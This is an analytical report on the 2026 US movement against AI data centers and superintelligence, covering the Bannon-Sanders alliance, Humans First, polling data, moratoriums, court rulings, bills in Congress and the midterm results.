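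On September 15, the institute brought Bannon and Sanders to the same stage in Washington. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue (Curi, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, 2026). The two men share a complaint about who holds power as much as a fear of AI. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Two weeks earlier, Sanders had said that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

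Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. A government could in principle do both, and a shortage of chips might make China more willing to negotiate. But a treaty requires inspectors in both countries and some trust between them, and that trust would be hard to build during the "quarantine" Bannon called for.

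They might also disagree about what to ban. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a much lower bar than far exceeding people at nearly everything, and some people would argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the summary's definition.

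Neither Bannon nor Sanders can get his party to adopt his position on AI. Trump has ignored Bannon's advice on it, and Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that Democrats who may run for president in 2028 avoided taking a position on Sanders's pause. But most Democrats who were asked about Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers in late 2025 rejected it, and by August 2026 candidates of both parties supported pauses in their states, so politicians' caution about limiting superintelligence may also fade.

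### Environmental groups, unions and local coalitions

Cooperation is easier in a single town, where opponents of a data center don't have to agree about China. Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, told Engelfried that data centers weren't a partisan issue because nobody wants much higher electricity bills or a water shortage. Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which protects Southern forests, said the speed of the proposals had caught many organizations "flat-footed", so residents had to do the early organizing themselves. This helps explain the mixed crowds, since neighbors were already working together before national groups on either side could divide them by party.

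Activists in liberal cities have also looked for rural allies. In the fall of 2025, the climate group 350 Seattle and the local Democratic Socialists of America held panel discussions on data centers. They hoped to support towns in central Washington, where data centers had already been proposed, until companies sought permits in Seattle itself.

Labor is divided. The AFL-CIO and SAG-AFTRA signed the declaration against superintelligence, but data centers provide construction work, and Axios reports that many politicians backed the centers partly to help local unions. Even if both their unions signed, electricians get work wiring data centers, while actors face models that can copy their voices.

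### What keeps the two sides apart

Immigration is probably the hardest subject to avoid. Jennifer Wilkes, one of the Kenilworth protesters, mostly supports Trump's immigration police. On August 13, scores of young people marched in Union County, which includes Kenilworth, against the Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr. They objected that he took money from AI companies whose technology helps to deport residents, according to *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article by two activists. The march was one of more than 40 protests that month. At another, over 300 people rallied outside the New York office of Palantir, which supplies the immigration police.

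Wilkes would be unlikely to attend either of those protests, though Humans First shares the marchers' opposition to unconstitutional surveillance, which it states in its charter. The test of that principle would be whether the group objected when Trump's own immigration police used the technology.

The left also asks for more than local control, which is what Humans First says it wants. Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania had written a bill to protect local control, but protesters still gathered at his office on August 12 to demand that he oppose more data centers in the state and refuse donations from technology billionaires. In Ypsilanti, Michigan, where residents are fighting a data center for nuclear weapons research, the crowd chanted that they didn't want it "anywhere".

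Climate change could divide MAGA activists from other opponents of AI once companies start to compromise. Humans First listed air pollution and energy among the dangers for its July rallies, but not the climate. If developers built gas plants to supply their own power, as Vice President JD Vance wants, many conservatives might be satisfied, but a climate group like 350 Seattle would have a new reason to object.

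Amy Kremer still hopes to persuade Trump, and sharing a platform with people who insult him would make that harder. Sanders, for example, told the September audience that the president's "ignorance" about AI was "truly embarrassing". Conservative critics had already pointed to a Green Party chapter's rally when they called Kremer's group a left-wing front.

Progressives also have reasons to avoid working with Humans First. Some were worried about the group before the Kenilworth rally, and Kremer's role in the January 6 rally gives them reason to worry. The group could also use the issue of data centers to win votes for Republicans, and its spokesman has described winning those votes as part of MAGA's purpose.

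That worry is reasonable in an election, when a progressive who helps Humans First find supporters may be helping the other party. It matters less at a planning meeting, where a council member faces the same full room regardless of who filled it. The Kenilworth residents set a workable example by running their own rally.

### Violence and the response to it

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Someone also fired shots at an Indiana councilman's house that year, as disputes over data centers grew angrier. No known evidence connects Humans First to either attack.

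PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, and the group said none explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. The case of Stop AI co-founder Kirchner supports her claim better than Moreno-Gama's does. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders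 during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April.

Even a true warning about AI can frighten someone into a crime, which is a reason to watch for radicalization but not to stop warning people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks ignoring peaceful critics could make violence more likely. He gave the example of the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

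## What the opposition to data centers has achieved

In November 2026, about 40 American communities voted to limit data centers, and New York had already stopped new construction of the largest ones for a year. Construction nationwide still continued to grow. Many of the victories came from local campaigns older than Humans First, so it is hard to tell what the group added.

### What the polls measure

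News reports often merge opposition to a nearby data center, support for regulating AI, and support for a ban on superintelligence. Pollsters ask about each separately, and have asked about data centers far more often than about superintelligence.

Between March 2 and 18, 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they favored "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that about seven in ten opposed it, 48% strongly. Only 7% strongly favored it. In Gallup's detailed results (2026), 76% of women opposed it, compared with 68% of men.

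In June, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people found less opposition. Volcovici and Lange reported that 57% would oppose a data center in their community. Another 14% would accept one, and nearly three in ten took neither side, compared with 3% in Gallup's poll. Gallup offered four answers, all for or against, so people with no firm view probably picked one.

The number of Republicans who object depends even more on who is asking and how.

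| Poll | Date (2026) | Location of the data center | Republicans opposed | Democrats opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | In your area | 63% | 75% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June | In your community | About 50% | About 67% |
| Politico/Public First | July | Within 3 miles of home | 33% (Trump voters) | 53% (Harris voters) |
| University of Massachusetts | August | In your community | 52% | 76% |

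The July figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, and the August figures from Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), which the Massachusetts researchers wrote. They surveyed 1,000 adults and found 65% opposed. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* also found 65% opposed, in a survey of more than 3,200 people. Democrats are more opposed than Republicans in every poll, but these numbers don't show whether most Republicans oppose data centers.

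Many Republicans agree with Trump that the country should build data centers but agree with Humans First in opposing them locally. In April, about half of Republican voters supported building data centers nationally, while 53% to 55% opposed building them in their own area, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Fewer than a quarter of Democrats supported construction even nationally.

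In January, the Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults about the effects of data centers, in its first survey on the subject. A quarter of them had never heard of data centers. *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 39% of all adults thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, while 4% thought they were mostly good. For home energy costs, the figures were 38% and 6%. But more people expected data centers to help local jobs and tax revenue than to hurt them. So the public already accepted part of the industry's case before most of the protests began, but still opposed the buildings.

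Offering neighbors money may not persuade them to accept data centers. Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appears to have backfired, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026), which presents a post-midterm poll.

Opinion on regulating AI has hardly changed in the meantime. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) compares a survey of 1,320 adult citizens, taken from June 16 to July 19, with one that ended in March. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If growing fear of AI had turned people against data centers, both numbers should have gone up.

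The best-known polls on superintelligence come from groups that campaign against it. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, reported that 63% of Americans wanted laws to actively prevent superintelligent AI. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% of 2,000 adults thought companies should not develop superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, or should never develop it. Both groups used ordinary survey methods, but they chose the questions. The 64% also combines people who never want superintelligence with people who only want it to be safe first, and few respondents are likely to say that companies should build something before it is safe. The polls are decent evidence that the public is uneasy, but weak evidence that it would support a ban once opponents had explained the ban's drawbacks.

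### Blocked, delayed and canceled projects

The most widely quoted measure of the opposition's success comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That roughly equaled the total for all of 2025.

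Data Center Watch sells the list of projects, and the free summary doesn't define "blocked" or "delayed". A delay might be a council postponing its vote by a month or a lawsuit lasting years, and in either case the company may still build the project. In Data Center Watch's first report, published in 2025, delayed projects made up $46 billion of a $64 billion total. If the proportion was similar in early 2026, opponents had stopped about $36 billion of the $130 billion in projects.

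The cause of a delay can also be hard to identify, because a project that faces protests may be waiting for equipment as well. In February, the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data center projects due to open in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Later counts were lower, as the table shows.

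| Period | Counted by | What it covers | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Not given | $98 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

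The 2025 figure comes from Data Center Watch (2025), and the count of 45 projects comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The dollar values vary widely because one very large campus can be worth more than a dozen ordinary projects.

The last row is the most informative because it leaves out delays. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites findings from Relae, a firm that tracks these projects, that community opposition ended 16 of them between July and September, up from seven in the same months of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven and blocked four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Public officials therefore stopped 11 of the 16, and a company can't reverse those decisions by waiting for the protests to end. It can still go to court, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being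 built in their community* (2026) reports that developers have begun to fight back and win.

The research firm Cleanview counted 710 data centers in operation in June and another 1,062 planned, so the 16 projects that opponents canceled in a quarter were about 1.5% of those planned. The share by value was probably higher, because the canceled projects averaged $4 billion each. The opposition has made data centers riskier to propose, but Uko (2026) noted in September, in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, that investment was still rising. Industrial Info Resources reached a similar conclusion about new construction in *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*.

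### Moratoriums in the states and towns

State lawmakers filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums. Members of both parties sponsored them.

Maine nearly became the first state to adopt one. At the end of March, its bill was one House vote from passage. The legislature went on to pass it, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. Communities across the country then turned to ballot measures, which no governor can veto, and MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, connects that shift to Mills's veto.

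New York went first instead, with a one-year moratorium that Governor Hochul signed in July. It covers new "hyperscale" data centers, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies use. State officials are using the time to write rules for developers. A large data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a one-year pause is a smaller setback for a company than it may sound, if the state lets the moratorium lapse.

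Texas may matter more, because it has far more data center construction. Around the beginning of August, Governor Abbott ordered a pause in connecting data centers to the grid and an audit of the projects. The order did not ban construction, but a data center that isn't connected can't operate unless its owner builds a power plant.

Many local governments have stopped waiting for a developer to show up. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several that acted before anyone had proposed a project there:

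- Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring Minnesota town.
- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months from the end of June.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August because developers had approached its neighbors.
- Independence County, Arkansas, stopped data centers through 2031 because its water supply is limited.

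Towns lose little by adopting these measures, because they give up only a project they might never have been offered. The measures also spread. When one town bars data centers, developers look at the next, which then has a reason to act quickly. This makes it harder to move a refused project to a nearby town, though most of the country remains open to developers.

### The ruling in Imperial County

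The activists' best-known court victory came in September, when the City of Imperial and the Sierra Club persuaded a judge to throw out the county's approval of the data center there. The city sued the county because the site is on county land, while the people most affected live in or near the city.

According to Niebla, the judge found that the county broke the law by letting the project skip an environmental review it should have gone through. California's Environmental Quality Act generally requires local officials to study a project's likely harm to the environment before they approve it. They may skip the study when the law gives them no choice about granting the permit, as with a garage that meets the building code.

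The judge did not find that the data center would use too much water or power. Even if the developer loses its appeal, the county can carry out the review and approve the project again once its moratorium ends. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts. Residents elsewhere in California could make the same argument where officials have skipped a review, but many states, including Texas, have no similar law.

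Even so, a review would give residents most of what they had asked for. The developer would have to publish estimates of water use, noise and emissions, and the county would have to respond to objections in writing.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed neither a moratorium on data centers nor a law on the most advanced AI models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause data center construction nationally, but it had little chance of passing under Republican control. After the midterms, some leading House Democrats also called for a national moratorium, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, according to the planning news site McLaren writes for. That committee decides which bills reach the House floor, so McGovern's support matters more than most members'. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding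 him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three other proposals, which deal with frontier AI itself. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is almost exactly what Humans First and its allies asked Trump for in May. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest to what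 opponents of superintelligence want. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

These bills have little visible MAGA support. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. The MONITOR Act is awkward for Humans First because Schiff led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial. Even a Republican who agreed with the whole bill would have trouble defending Schiff's legislation to Trump's voters. The activists endorsed the idea of approval before release when they thought Trump might propose it, and they could help by endorsing it no matter who does.

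### The November elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored tighter limits in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned them altogether. A Wisconsin community will hold a vote on any development costing more than $450 million.

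Other counts differ slightly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives two exceptions instead of one. Humans First counted 46 victories in 47 votes, probably because it included some from earlier in the year. A few of the measures were only advisory, including some in Illinois, and one in Kansas was about battery storage. The result is lopsided by any count, but it doesn't show how the whole country would vote, because measures like these reach the ballot mainly where people are already angry.

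The effect of data centers on the races for office is harder to judge. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada and Ohio. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026), who works for a group critical of corporate power, thinks data centers help explain the size of the victory. Garofalo also gives other reasons to expect some kind of Democratic win, including high prices, the war in Iran and the usual losses of a president's party.

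Several candidates who campaigned hard against data centers won their midterm races. Sherrod Brown, who called Jon Husted "the face of data centers", won the Ohio Senate race. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham after running advertisements about "Data Center Darline", according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Graham had received $4.5 million from donors who favor rapid AI development. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* that opposition to data centers was also behind a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

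Newsweek also scored every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". But Republicans in general scored as boosters on data centers, so many of the losers would have been boosters whatever voters cared about. It would be more useful to compare the losers with Republicans who kept similar seats. One of the 13 was Rob Bresnahan, despite his bill to protect local control. In Texas, Republicans lost both the Senate race and the governorship, although Ken Paxton and Abbott had called for a pause. Changing position on data centers was evidently not enough to save a candidate in such a bad year.

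In exit polls, a majority of voters said that AI data centers were crucial or a major factor in their vote, but in an October NBC News poll, only 3% named them as the country's most important issue. These results are compatible, because people readily agree that a subject matters when a pollster raises it, and few would rank data centers above the cost of living. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, says that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to offer. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try the issue.

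### The "data center penalty"

Humans First made its own estimate of the effect by comparing election returns in 1,540 counties across 16 states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states. Among counties that Trump won by at least 20 points in 2024, the gap was 2.1 points.

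Those gaps are not adjusted for other differences between counties. Companies look for power lines, fiber-optic cables and available land, often near growing suburbs, and such places might have moved toward Democrats anyway. Humans First adjusted one comparison for past voting, population, race, recent trends and whether a county was rural. A gap of 1.1 points remained in strongly Republican counties where projects were still at the proposal stage. If the points refer to the margin between the parties, that is about 110 votes in a county with 10,000 voters.

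Republican vote totals in the strongly Republican host counties fell by an extra 1.1%, while Democratic totals did not change significantly. If data centers were the cause, they mostly led Republicans to stay home rather than vote Democratic. That would fit Humans First's message to the party that it can win these voters back.

The group has a stake in the result, but it admitted in its memo that it had found an association, not proof. The Daily Yonder, a news site about rural America, found that data centers had a mixed effect in rural counties. Even a modest penalty would worry Republicans, because about 80% of planned data centers are in mainly Republican states, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026).

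### What Humans First can take credit for

The memo measures the effect of data centers on the Republican vote, not the effect of Humans First. Most of the opposition's growth came before Humans First organized its first rally against data centers. Opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of projects in the second quarter of 2025, before the group existed. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), before Humans First took up the issue.

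The ballot measures have local origins too. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of about 12,000, apparently became the first in the country to hold a referendum prompted by a data center. Katzenberger (2026), in *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*, describes the residents' campaign. The residents won, and Krawczyk (2026), in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, correctly expected other towns to copy them. By August 11, before the bus left Texas, voters had decided four such measures, all in favor of tighter limits (Ballotpedia, 2026). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the November results to a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years.

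Public opinion also shifted mostly before the national protests. Annenberg recorded its 12-point rise in a survey that ended on July 19, one day after the protests, so they can't have caused much of it. Republican opposition was no higher in the Massachusetts poll in August than in Gallup's in March, but the questions differed too much to establish a trend.

Humans First can more plausibly claim to have changed how the press and politicians saw the opposition. It gave 142 scattered rallies a common date, which turned a series of local stories into a national one. Its county memo also gave Republicans a non-environmental reason to listen. These effects are hard to measure, and Republican candidates could have responded to the polls without the group's help.

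Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the places where the bus stopped with similar places that had a disputed project but no visit, and checking whether councils, polls or votes moved differently afterward. They would have to account for how the group chose its stops, since it went to places like Imperial where residents were already winning. With only 35 stops, a small effect would also be hard to detect. If swings in comparable counties typically vary by about three points, the average over those stops has a margin of error of about one point, and a bus tour would have to be unusually persuasive to move votes by more than that.

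Records of individual decisions would probably be better evidence. Texas had more of the July rallies than any other state, and Abbott ordered his pause and audit about two weeks later. But he was also facing a difficult election and a strained power grid, so the timing is only weak evidence that the rallies influenced him. Emails and calendars from the governor's office, which journalists can request under the state's public records law, might show whether anyone there was thinking about Humans First. An official's statement on the record that the group had changed his mind would be even stronger evidence.
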